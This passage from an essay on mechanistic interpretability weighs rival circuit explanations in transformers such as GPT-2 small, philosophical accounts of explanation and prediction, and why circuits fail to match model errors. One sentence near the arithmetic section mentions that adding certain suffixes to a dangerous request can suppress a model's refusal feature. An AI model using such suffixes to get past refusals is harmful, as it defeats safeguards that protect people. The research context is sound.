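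Makou and colleagues also tested their method on a case where they knew the mechanisms differed, because a method that never finds different mechanisms would give the same result. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pairing after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

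Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits vary: the search is noisy, several small subgraphs work equally well, or the model itself contains several independent routes. Their results directly support the first two but do not establish the third. A and B would have to be independent routes in the model to count as rival mechanisms.

The transfer results also don't justify concluding that there is a single mechanism, because two different copying mechanisms could each work for both rare and common words. The researchers also swapped activations between bands, and the outputs followed the swap at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But these swaps worked best in late layers (in Pythia-410M, the last of 24), where the model has probably already computed its answer. The best evidence for a single mechanism is that the shared edges are rich in previous token heads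 and induction heads. These heads are known to work together to copy sequences, and circuits that differ in their other edges can all copy this way.

### Two fallacies about mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann describe two mistakes that people make when they expect a single mechanism. Both involve what they call sound circuitry, meaning internal structure that tracks a task's domain well enough to give reliable answers when it governs the output. The localisation fallacy has four steps:

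1. In one set of cases, a model performs a task using a sound circuit, C.
2. In another set of cases, the model does not use C for the task.
3. Therefore no sound circuitry underlies its performance in the second set.
4. Therefore the model does not understand the domain in those cases, which casts doubt on its understanding altogether.

The first two statements are experimental findings, and both can be true. The third follows only if C is the only sound circuitry the model could be using. No experiment on the first set of cases can show that, because C being enough for the task doesn't rule out something else being enough too. The fourth depends on the third, but would not follow even if the third were true, since a model could lack sound circuitry for some cases and have it for others.

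Queloz and Beckmann regard A, B and the other circuits from the same study as the clearest challenge to the idea of one privileged mechanism. These circuits are weaker evidence than Queloz and Beckmann suggest, but the criticism of the fallacy requires only that a second circuit is possible. Franco and colleagues provide a more convincing example. They found that the order of the names in IOI changes the signals that heads receive. If someone knew the signals for one order and did not find them in the other, they would be wrong to conclude that the model was guessing, but they would need new evidence about how it found the answer.

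The heuristic exclusion fallacy runs in a similar way:

1. In a set of cases, a model's performance depends partly on a cheap heuristic, H.
2. H alone would not be sound circuitry for those cases.
3. Therefore the performance does not come from sound circuitry.
4. Therefore it does not show understanding.

A weakness in one part of a mechanism isn't necessarily a weakness of the whole. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, and another uses the final digits to work out that it ends in 5. Neither is a sound way to add on its own, but together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. The combination works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. This example doesn't show that every combination of heuristics is sound, so a researcher has to test the combination.

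The addition example also shows how explanations can seem to be rivals when they are not. If one researcher found the pathway that estimates the sum and another found the pathway that computes the final digit, each might publish a mechanism for addition. Each could describe their pathway correctly, but neither pathway would be sufficient because the model needs both to produce the answer.

### Choosing by usefulness

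When rival explanations pass the same tests, one response is to stop asking which is true. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could require only that an explanation support prediction and control, which means rejecting the fourth step of the uniqueness argument. They mention a dispute about distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation to find a variable. Critics pointed out that its interventions might activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations can still be used to predict and control the network.

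This is reasonable when the rival explanations give the same answer to everything the user will ask. But testing their predictions can also show that they are not equally good. If the three-edge subgraph counts names, it should not clearly favour either name when each occurs twice. Each name does occur twice in Wang and colleagues' sentences with an extra mention of Mary, and GPT-2 still usually favoured "Mary". Counting may contribute to the answer, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

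### Comparing explanatory virtues

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by asking which explains the data better. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) brings together four philosophical views of what makes one explanation better than another. On the Bayesian view, it depends on how probable the explanation was beforehand and how probable it makes the data. On the Kuhnian view, named after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the criteria are accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. On the Deutschian view, named after the physicist David Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing a detail would ruin it. On the nomological view, a good explanation derives the phenomenon from general laws.

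Requiring explanations to be hard to vary is especially useful in this case. A bare list of A's edges is easy to vary, since B's edges do the task just as well. Wang and colleagues' account is harder to vary, because most of its predictions about interventions would fail if the S-inhibition heads and the name movers exchanged roles. Simplicity is less helpful and can mislead, because the three-edge subgraph is far simpler than the circuit of 26 heads.

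Explanatory virtues such as sparsity cannot always single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity failed to do so in their networks, and they ask whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected for using one more node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other. The two tie on any criterion that treats both sides alike.

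### Explanations as statistical estimates

The same paper proposes that researchers treat explanations as estimates, with uncertainty and alternatives to rule out. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. The equivalent in AI is a method that finds an explanation in a network with random weights. In the paper's example, a probe trained on a random BERT model still has some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

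In this framework, a researcher has to specify a range of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The expected error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E[D(q(M), e(q))]

Here q is a question drawn from the chosen range, q(M) is the network's true answer, e(q) is the explanation's answer and D measures the difference between the two answers. One such question is what the network would output if a certain neuron had a certain value. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest expected error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore.

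A search that gives different circuits on different samples may simply need more data, but no amount of data can separate two explanations that give the same answers to every question in the range. When the permitted explanations are so flexible that many of them fit, as with unrestricted alignment maps, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting them. When the network contains several pathways that are each enough for the behaviour, it recommends asking more questions, usually through more precise interventions. The edge-pruning result fits this advice, since the circuits became more alike when they had to match the whole output distribution. Asking fewer questions never helps to choose between explanations that are all exactly right, because it only removes chances to tell them apart.

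A basic check is to repeat the whole analysis on, say, 20 copies of the model with randomised weights. If the trained model scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This would be a good test of whether an optimised search can build a circuit out of almost anything. But if A and B both did better than circuits from the random copies, this check could not be used to choose between them.

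Someone who believes that a network runs one particular algorithm can accept that several explanations of its behaviour are sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Without it, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit equally well. Makou and colleagues suggest a simple version for circuits, running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

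Reporting the set weakens the fourth step of the uniqueness argument while keeping truth as the goal. If the set includes every serious candidate, the claims that all its members share are well supported, even if nobody can tell which member is correct. In the copying task, these might include the claim that induction heads find the earlier sequence and copy what followed it, but not the claim that the model depends on an edge that only some of the circuits contain. An explanation can therefore be sufficient without being the only one, provided that what it has to explain does not depend on details that differ between the candidates.

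## Whether explaining an output requires predicting it

GPT-2 small has its name mover heads on every prompt, but when a sentence mentions Mary an extra time, the model sometimes prefers "John". Even an explanation with no serious rivals can fit one output and give the wrong idea of the next. Some people will conclude that the heads never explained "Mary" at all:

1. An adequate explanation of an output would have allowed someone to predict it.
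2. The circuit or feature is sometimes present without the output.
3. So the circuit or feature does not explain the output, even when they occur together.

If this argument is sound, it rules out most explanations of language models, because hardly anyone claims that a circuit produces its output in every context.

The second premise depends on what "present" means. Head 9.9's weights are present on every prompt, so their presence doesn't explain any particular output. The explanation for "Mary" might instead be that the head attends to "Mary" on this prompt and adds a vector that raises that name's logit. If "present" means that the head does this, the premise is true, because other components can still do more to favour "John". If "present" refers to the model's complete state after its last layer, the premise is false, because that state determines the logits. The argument therefore applies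 to explanations that cite only part of what the model did, as nearly all circuit explanations do.

### Explanation as prediction in hindsight

The first premise comes from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which defines an explanation as a deductive argument from general laws and particular conditions to a description of the event. In one example, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew the laws and the thermometer's construction could have predicted both movements. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether people already know that the event has happened.

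Hempel and Oppenheim recognise that everyday explanations seldom meet this standard. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, though nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Hempel and Oppenheim consider such an explanation incomplete because it states no laws and omits many of the relevant conditions. They would presumably say the same of an explanation of a model's output "Mary" that cites three attention heads.

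By 1965 Hempel had also given an account of explanations that rest on statistical laws. These explanations only have to show that the event was probable. For example, penicillin explains why a patient who took it recovered from a streptococcal infection, because it cures a high percentage of such infections. This account weakens the argument above, because the argument's second premise uses the word "sometimes". Suppose the model favours the right name on 99 of every 100 prompts on which the name movers copy it. Their copying is an excellent reason to expect that name, and the one failure does not disqualify the explanation. The argument works only if failures are common or if explanations must be deductive.

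The full symmetry claim also includes the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel left open whether this converse is true. Small white spots inside the cheeks predict the later symptoms of measles, but few people would say the spots explain the fever. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of a barometer, whose sudden fall predicts a storm without causing it.

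Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, deals with the barometer through a relation he calls screening off. Within a class of cases A, a fact D screens off a fact C from an outcome B if

P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C)

A falling barometer and a widespread fall in air pressure both predict a storm near a certain house. For someone who knows about the air pressure, the barometer doesn't improve the prediction. Knowing the air pressure does improve a prediction based on the barometer, because barometers can malfunction. So the fall in air pressure, not the barometer reading, explains the storm.

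Predicting an output is not enough to explain it, because the activity that a probe reads may predict the output without helping to cause it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. Such activity adds nothing to the explanation once a researcher accounts for the activity that later layers use. The two may occur together on every ordinary prompt, so the researcher has to intervene on the network to separate them.

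### Paresis and the probability of the outcome

Scriven's best-known objection to the first premise concerns paresis, a disease that develops in a small percentage of people with untreated syphilis and in no one else. A doctor who learns that a patient has untreated syphilis should still predict that the patient won't develop paresis. But Scriven held that when a patient does develop paresis, the syphilis explains it. If he was right, an explanation can be adequate even when it would have supported the wrong prediction.

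Hempel replied that a necessary condition does not in general explain what follows. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstake, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won. He also used skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation to illustrate why the paresis case is tempting. Most people who are exposed do not get cancer, but suppose some people are sensitive and always get it after strong exposure. A patient's cancer is then evidence that she is sensitive, and her exposure and sensitivity together explain it. If anyone could have tested her sensitivity in advance, they could also have predicted the cancer from those two facts.

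Hempel called this kind of explanation self-evidencing, because the event is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of the facts that explain it. He did not consider it circular, since the explanation is not meant to prove that the event happened. Suppose a researcher explains the output "Mary" by saying that the name movers copied her name and nothing outweighed them. This explanation is self-evidencing if the only evidence that nothing outweighed them is that the model preferred "Mary". Unlike the doctor, the researcher can measure the other components' contributions, so there is little excuse for inferring them from the output.

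Salmon argues that a fact helps explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability, even if the outcome remains improbable. Untreated syphilis helps explain paresis because it raises the probability of paresis from very low to somewhat less low. Salmon also imagines a man who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so it follows deductively that this man will not. The argument has true premises and predicts the outcome with certainty, but the pills explain nothing, because he would not have become pregnant without them. Salmon later wrote that high probability has no particular virtue in itself and that what matters is getting the objective probabilities right.

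Hempel's and Salmon's standards can disagree about a circuit. Suppose a head is active on 1,000 prompts, and the model gives a certain answer on 200 of them but on only 10 when a researcher ablates the head. Hempel would not count the head's activity as an explanation of the answer, because the answer is still improbable when the head is active. By Salmon's standard, the activity is clearly relevant. Now suppose the model gives an answer on 950 of the 1,000 prompts where another head is active, whether or not that head is ablated. The head's activity predicts the answer well but does not help explain it, unless other components are compensating for the ablation (self-repair). Salmon's standard gives the more sensible result in both cases.

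Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepts most of the criticisms of Hempel but still holds that an explanation must make its outcome probable. He adds that the probabilities must be objective, because people's expectations do not explain why a coin lands tails. The second requirement is worth keeping even if one rejects the first. A researcher's surprise at an output depends partly on how much the researcher knew, so it is a poor guide to what produced the output.

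### Causes that can fail to have their effects

Elizabeth Anscombe questioned the assumption behind the first premise, that a cause must make its effect inevitable. Suppose someone catches a contagious disease after a single contact with a person who has it. Everyone will agree that the contact was the cause, but a doctor asked beforehand whether it would lead to infection could only have said "maybe". People are often better at tracing an effect back to its cause than at predicting an effect from its cause. Anscombe concluded that causation consists in the effect coming from the cause, and that whether the effect had to come is a separate question.

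A cause that necessitates its effect, in Anscombe's sense, can still fail to produce it if something intervenes. Rabies necessitates death because it always kills unless something, such as treatment, prevents it. A bomb wired to a Geiger counter near radioactive material is different, because it may not go off even if nothing prevents it. A name mover head is like rabies. If it copies "Mary" and the model still ranks "John" higher, something else in the model prevented the head's usual effect.

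Anscombe made a similar point about the temperature at which a substance catches fire. If a substance ignites at a certain temperature, a sample may still fail to ignite there, but the failure must have a cause. A researcher could likewise say that when head 9.9 copies a name, the model favours that name unless there is a reason it doesn't. This claim doesn't predict any particular output, but a researcher who accepts it should look for a reason when the model doesn't favour the copied name.

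James Woodward argues that a generalisation can explain without holding everywhere, provided that it continues to hold under some range of interventions. For example, a spring exerts a force proportional to its extension until it is overstretched. The rule still explains the force at moderate extensions because it correctly describes how the force would have differed at another moderate extension.

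Williams and colleagues draw on Woodward to argue that mechanistic explanations show how someone might change or control a phenomenon. For example, Wang and colleagues' formula for the S-inhibition heads gives the effect of inverting either of the heads' signals in one kind of sentence. It doesn't cover sentences that repeat the indirect object's name, just as Hooke's law doesn't cover a broken spring.

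Under this approach, a researcher can protect any explanation by narrowing its scope after each failure, until it covers only the prompts on which it has already succeeded. The researcher therefore has to state the scope before the test, in terms that someone can apply without seeing the output.

Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, describes explanation as a cognitive tool that helps people generate new predictions, though she does not want to revive the symmetry claim. On this view, an explanation of why the model outputs "Mary" need not have predicted "Mary" from the heads alone, but it should lead to some prediction that researchers could not have made without it, such as which name the model will favour after they invert a particular signal. An explanation that leads to no such prediction is hard to distinguish from a description of what happened.

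### Whether a ground must necessitate what it grounds

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about whether the full ground of a fact can be present without the fact it grounds. The ground of a fact is that in virtue of which the fact holds. For example, a ball is coloured in virtue of being red. The comparison is only an analogy, because grounding is usually not causal, whereas an attention head causes changes in the logits.

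Gideon Rosen and Kelly Trogdon think a full ground guarantees the fact it grounds, just as a ball's being red guarantees that it is coloured. The view is appealing because if the supposed ground is present in two cases but the fact holds in only one, something else must distinguish them. It seems arbitrary to leave that out of the full ground.

Stephan Leuenberger (2014) and Alexander Skiles (2015) deny that grounds must necessitate what they ground. Leuenberger argues that physical facts might ground an experience without necessitating it, for example if something non-physical could have blocked the experience but did not exist. A more ordinary example is the generalisation that everyone in a room is a doctor, when Ann, Ben and Carla are doctors and nobody else is there. The three facts do not guarantee the generalisation, since a lawyer could have walked in. Philosophers on Rosen's side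 will add "and there is nobody else in the room" to the ground. Those on Skiles's side can treat the lawyer's absence as a condition under which the three facts alone ground the generalisation.

Jonathan Dancy drew a similar distinction between reasons and enabling conditions. If someone promised to help a friend move house, the promise is a reason to help, but it would not be one if the friend had extracted it by threats. The absence of threats enables the promise to be a reason, but is not a second reason to help.

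Consider what has to be true for head 9.9 to make GPT-2 small favour "Mary":

- The head attends mainly to "Mary" and copies her name to the last position.
- The S-inhibition heads have steered attention away from "John".
- The model's final step reads the copied vector as support for the token "Mary".
- The negative name movers and other components do not lower her logit by more than the name movers raise it.

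On Rosen and Trogdon's view, the head's copying is at most a partial ground, and the full ground includes everything else on the list and probably more. Someone who accepts enabling conditions can instead call the copying the ground and treat some of the other items as conditions for its success. No ablation could settle which description is right, because both sides expect the same result from every experiment.

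Either way, it does not follow that the head's copying explains nothing. If the copying is the ground, it explains "Mary" under suitable conditions, and if it is only a partial ground, it gives part of the explanation. The original argument would also need the premise that part of an explanation is no explanation at all, which is very hard to believe. Its two premises do support the weaker conclusion that a statement about the head alone is incomplete, which is all that Hempel and Oppenheim said about the burst tyre.

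### What a failed prediction means in a network

Some of the best counterexamples to the first premise involve chance. Salmon describes an alloy of radioactive uranium and stable lead in which one atom decays during a particular minute. Knowing that the atom was uranium helps explain the decay, even though any given uranium atom was very unlikely to decay in that minute. According to physics, no further fact would have identified in advance which atom would decay, so the explanation leaves nothing out.

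Language models do not provide cases like this, because the weights and the prompt fix the logits, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. If a researcher knows that the head copied "Mary" but cannot tell which name the model favours, the explanation leaves something out.

Salmon's measure of inhomogeneity makes this more precise. He calls a class of cases homogeneous if no further division of it would change the probability of the outcome. His extreme example is a series of tosses, half with a two-headed coin and half with a two-tailed one. Someone who doesn't know which coin is in use gives heads a probability of 1/2, while someone who knows gives it 0 or 1. Salmon takes the variance of the better-informed probabilities and multiplies it by 4 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The variance here is 1/4, so the series gets the maximum score of 1.

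Given complete information about a network, the probability that the model favours "Mary" is always 0 or 1. If the model favours her on a proportion p of the prompts in some class, the inhomogeneity of that class is therefore 4p(1 − p). This is 0.36 for p = 0.9, 1 for p = 0.5, and zero only when the model always or never favours her. Salmon may have been right to deny that the explanation of paresis is valuable only because we hope for a fuller one, but for a network the fuller explanation certainly exists.

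After the network computes probabilities for the next token, software may pick one at random according to them. If the network gives "Mary" a probability of one half, even someone who understood the network perfectly could predict whether "Mary" would appear with no better than even odds. If explaining an output required predicting it confidently, nobody could explain why "Mary" appeared. It makes more sense to explain the probability, which the network determines, than the software's random draw.

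Determinism seems to support Hempel's reply, since every incomplete explanation of a logit has a completion that would have predicted it. But the completion may not be useful. The whole model together with the prompt predicts every logit, and so does a recording of the model's output. It is easy to add detail until the prediction succeeds, but harder to decide whether the missing detail belongs to the ground or to the background.

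What explains an output depends partly on the comparison. Untreated syphilis distinguishes people who develop paresis from people in general, but not from others with untreated syphilis, so explaining that second difference requires something else. Similarly, the S-inhibition heads are part of the explanation of why GPT-2 small favoured "Mary" over "John" on sentences like those Wang and colleagues used, because the heads' signals depend on which name occurs twice, and that determines the answer. A component that does the same thing on all these sentences is a background condition, even if the model does much worse without it. But the same component may be part of the explanation of why the model produced a name at all.

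Researchers could test this with two interventions they already use. First, they replace a component's activity with its activity on a similar sentence that has the opposite answer. If the model's answer changes to match, the component carries the difference between the answers and is a good candidate for the ground. If the answer stays the same, they set the component's activity to zero. If that ruins the answer, the component is probably an enabling condition. The test can go wrong when other components compensate, and its result applies only to the sentences compared, but it is still better than deciding by intuition what counts as background.

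A failed prediction affects the original explanation differently depending on its cause. If the prompt lacks an enabling condition, the explanation needs a narrower scope. If the head only seemed to copy names on the original sentences, the explanation was wrong. If the head does what the researcher said but other components outweigh it, as the negative name movers might, the explanation of the head's contribution is correct but lacks a way to weigh that contribution against the others.

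### Neurons as reasons of different strengths

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) proposes a method that treats each neuron as a reason for or against various propositions, such as "this image shows a 3". These reasons can be strong or weak. A neuron can count for several propositions at once, so the method doesn't require each neuron to have a single meaning.

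The researcher first chooses a set W of situations, for example 1,024 images with their labels. A proposition A is the set of situations in which it is true. The neuron's reasons vector x lists its activation in every situation, so x(w) is its activation in situation w. Let b(w) be the probability that an observer gives to w before learning about the neuron. Hornischer and Leitgeb define the observer's new probability for A as

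(b ∗ x)(A) = Σ_{w in A} e^{x(w)} b(w) / Σ_{w in W} e^{x(w)} b(w)

Situations in which the neuron is more active therefore gain probability at the expense of the others. The strength of the reason is half the natural logarithm of the change in the odds:

D = ½ log [(odds of A after the update) / (odds of A before it)]

Suppose A is true in half of the situations and all situations start out equally probable. A neuron has an activation of 1 wherever A is true and 0 elsewhere. This raises the probability of A from 0.5 to e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and the strength of the reason is 0.5. A second neuron has an activation of −2 wherever A is true and 0 elsewhere. Combining reasons means adding their vectors, which gives −1 where A is true. The probability of A then falls to e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 1), or about 0.27.

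The first neuron counts in favour of A just as much as before. Without it, the second neuron would have reduced the probability to 0.12. Anyone who looked only at the first neuron would expect A to be true and would usually be wrong, but that neuron's contribution is real and has a definite size. In this example, the strengths also add, since 0.5 and −1 give −0.5. They do not always add when a neuron's activation varies among the situations in which A is true.

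These probabilities belong to an imaginary observer, and Mellor's warning about expectations applies to them. A large strength also doesn't show that later parts of the network use the neuron's activation, so the method needs interventions to test this.

Hornischer and Leitgeb began with LeNet, a network that recognises handwritten digits. Strengths were fairly low in its early layers and higher in the later ones. In one test, they took images of a given digit and found the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against that digit. They changed each neuron's activation from a to m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average activation. For every digit except 1, this always made the network classify the images as a different digit. In a harder test, they tried to make the network classify images of other digits as one particular digit, by changing the activations of the 20 neurons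 that counted most strongly for that digit to m − 5a. This succeeded about 60% of the time for most digits.

Hornischer and Leitgeb then applied the method to the sentiment of film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They treated each coordinate of the residual stream as a neuron and measured its strength over 1,024 sentences. The model classified new sentences as "positive" or "negative" with 91.2% accuracy. For sentences correctly classified as positive, they changed the five coordinates that counted most strongly for positivity to m − 5a and set the five that counted most strongly against it to their averages. The answer changed to "negative" in 97.9% of cases. A similar intervention, with m − 7a, changed correct "negative" answers to "positive" in 98.6% of cases.

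These figures are impressive, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. With only two answers available, moving the model away from one means moving it to the other, and the success rate was much lower when the target was one digit out of ten. The interventions were also very large. If a coordinate's average is 1 and its current value is 2, m − 5a sets it to −9. The experiment shows that ten coordinates can control the answer, but a large enough change to a component can control an output that the component normally has little effect on. The intervention also took place in the last layer, just before the model computes its logits, so it affected them directly. It would help to know how often equally large changes to ten arbitrary coordinates reverse the answer.

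Adding up reasons works quite well for the last step of a transformer, where the heads' effects on a logit add up, apart from the final rescaling. It works less well for enabling conditions. The S-inhibition heads work through the name movers, so summing the two groups as separate reasons would hide this dependence. Counting the absence of threats as a second reason for keeping a promise would be a similar mistake. Hornischer and Leitgeb point out that the model's weights connect the neurons' vectors into a network of reasons, and they leave the search for circuits in that network to future work. The strengths alone measure how much each reason counts over a set of situations, without identifying what makes it count.

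## When a known mechanism is present and the output differs

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of the 100,000 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences that Zhang and colleagues generated. If Wang and colleagues' 26 heads explain the right answers, something else has to explain why the model sometimes goes wrong.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured two kinds of agreement separately. Correct agreement is the proportion of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the proportion of the model's wrong answers on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

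### Agreement on right and wrong answers

They tested circuits for IOI and for the docstring task, in which a small transformer completes Python documentation by naming the next argument of a function. These are the results under mean ablation:

| Task | Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI | ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
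| IOI | EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI | Edge pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring | Eight heads selected by hand | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring | EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Each IOI prompt has only two candidate names, so guessing at random would match half of the model's errors. All four IOI circuits matched fewer than half, which means they tend to give the right name when the model gives the wrong one. This is surprising for the three automated methods, because they search for a circuit that matches the model's probabilities for every word, whether or not the model is right.

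Errors were so rare in the search sentences that a circuit could fail to reproduce them with little penalty, but rarity is only part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct outputs. They also tested circuits on science questions and subtraction from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Errors were common on the harder science questions, where Gemma 2 got 38% of the search set wrong, but a circuit with 1% of the model's edges still matched 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

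The EAP-IG docstring circuit is the clearest exception because it matched errors slightly better than correct answers. A small gap can also reflect poor agreement on correct answers. Under resample ablation, the gap for the hand-selected docstring circuit shrank from 41 points to 8, mainly because that agreement fell to 47.2%.

### Small margins and biased outputs

When a model makes an error, its top two candidates often have similar scores, so even a slightly inaccurate circuit could reverse their order. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer for which the top two scores were about equally far apart. On these pairs, the 26 heads matched 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors. Every IOI circuit they tested still matched more of the right answers than of the errors under every ablation method.

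Results on the science questions were more mixed. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1's edges matched 80.0% of the model's right answers, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were close calls. That is lower than its 54.9% agreement on the model's errors, so this circuit had trouble with close calls in general. Gemma 2's circuits for the easier questions still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at several sizes.

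Adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name could also raise error agreement without explaining anything. The circuit would then choose that name more often and match some of the model's errors by chance. A real repair has to match more of the model's errors than this does, for the same loss of agreement on the prompts the model gets right.

### Restoring the omitted heads

Zhang and colleagues' repair passes this test. They chose 63 additions to Wang and colleagues' circuit from 3,574 possibilities, each of them one head at one position in the sentence. The additions raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement by 0.41 percentage points. The enlarged circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers. Adding a constant that lowered correct agreement by almost the same amount brought error agreement to only 20.4%, and random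 additions of a similar kind brought it to between 17% and 41%. The repair may lower correct agreement slightly more than 0.41 points, since the drop was 0.85 points in a further check on 5,200 sentences.

The additions work mostly through heads that were already in the circuit. In one example, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital, and Courtney gave a bone to someone. The original circuit outputs "Sara", while the enlarged one outputs "Courtney", as the model does. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, here the bone, which changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The name movers then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. Inserting only this altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

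They also replaced the information that the restored heads took from the object with the corresponding information for "snack", which corrected the answer in 107 of the 137 sentences. Holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed undid 68 of those corrections, so much of the object's effect passes through these heads. In fewer cases, five restored heads in the first layer changed how the model represented the right name, which made the name movers less likely to retrieve it.

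In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the prompts on which circuits differ most from their models. They suspected that heads outside the IOI circuit respond to romantic objects. The later experiments make that suspicion more plausible but don't show which property of an object matters.

The original circuit explains fairly well how GPT-2 small gets the right name, but it was wrong about most of the model's errors. The S-inhibition heads and name movers kept their assigned roles even when they produced mistakes, but the circuit left out some of their input.

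Defining which sentences the narrower reading covers is difficult. "Sentences that the model gets right" doesn't work because it depends on the model's answer. "Sentences whose object does not disturb the S-inhibition heads" would be better, but researchers can't yet say which objects those are. For now, the circuit explains the model's usual preference, and a researcher who wants to cite it for a single sentence has to check that the omitted inputs made no difference.

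### Sentences that should defeat the circuit

Researchers can also test a circuit on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) does this by repeating the recipient's name. If the algorithm drops every repeated name, it has no name left when both names occur twice. If it drops the most frequent name, it should choose the wrong name when the recipient's occurs three times.

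| Mentions of the recipient | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model's confidence in the right name fell, as Wang and colleagues had found, but the circuit's did not. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation. The heads that detect repetition can receive information from any name in the full model, but in the circuit they receive it only from the second mention of the giver, because the researchers ablated the other routes. The circuit's S-inhibition heads therefore always turn attention away from the giver, as the task requires. In the full model, one of these heads (8.6) divides its attention between the giver and the recipient.

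The ablation had in effect given the circuit information about which name to avoid. This may also explain some of its low error agreement, since there too the circuit did better than the model because it lacked inputs that would have led to wrong answers. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they recovered all the original components with some extra connections from the input. The explanation of the model's answers did not hold for the new sentences, even though the components carried over.

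### Four reasons for a wrong answer

An error can also mean that a model has no adequate mechanism for the case at hand. Queloz and Beckmann warn against assuming this, and give four reasons why sound circuitry might be present without deciding the output. Each leads to a different prediction about what a researcher should find:

| Reason | State of the sound components | What should correct the answer |
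|---|---|---|
| Not activated | Inactive or barely active | Activating them |
| Misapplied | Active, but working from wrong information | Correcting that information |
| Outweighed | Active and favouring the right answer | Strengthening them or ablating their rivals |
| Short of computation | Unable to finish in the layers available | Allowing intermediate steps |

The studies that Queloz and Beckmann cite fit these descriptions to varying degrees.

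### Arithmetic rules that contribute too little

One example of circuitry that isn't activated comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Much of the computation depends on MLP neurons that each follow a simple rule. One such neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can make 158 the most likely number. When the researchers ablated all the neurons that follow a given rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

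Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the wrong ones matched more of these neurons. This is evidence against the explanation that errors arose because too few rules applied. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on the prompts the model got wrong. Some neurons may have failed to activate on prompts that fit their rule, or they may have activated but added little to the right number. The total doesn't distinguish between these, so "not activated" is only a partial description of the errors.

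The researchers had also built their circuit only from prompts the model answered correctly, so it could easily be missing mechanisms that push the model towards wrong answers, as the IOI circuit was.

In Queloz and Beckmann's other example, which fits better, adding certain suffixes to a dangerous request can suppress a feature that would normally lead a model to refuse. The refusal mechanism is still in the weights, but the prompt no longer triggers it.

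### A taxi model that loses its place

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. The researchers reconstructed a street map from each model's turns and found that it looked little like the real one. They concluded that the models' internal maps were incoherent.

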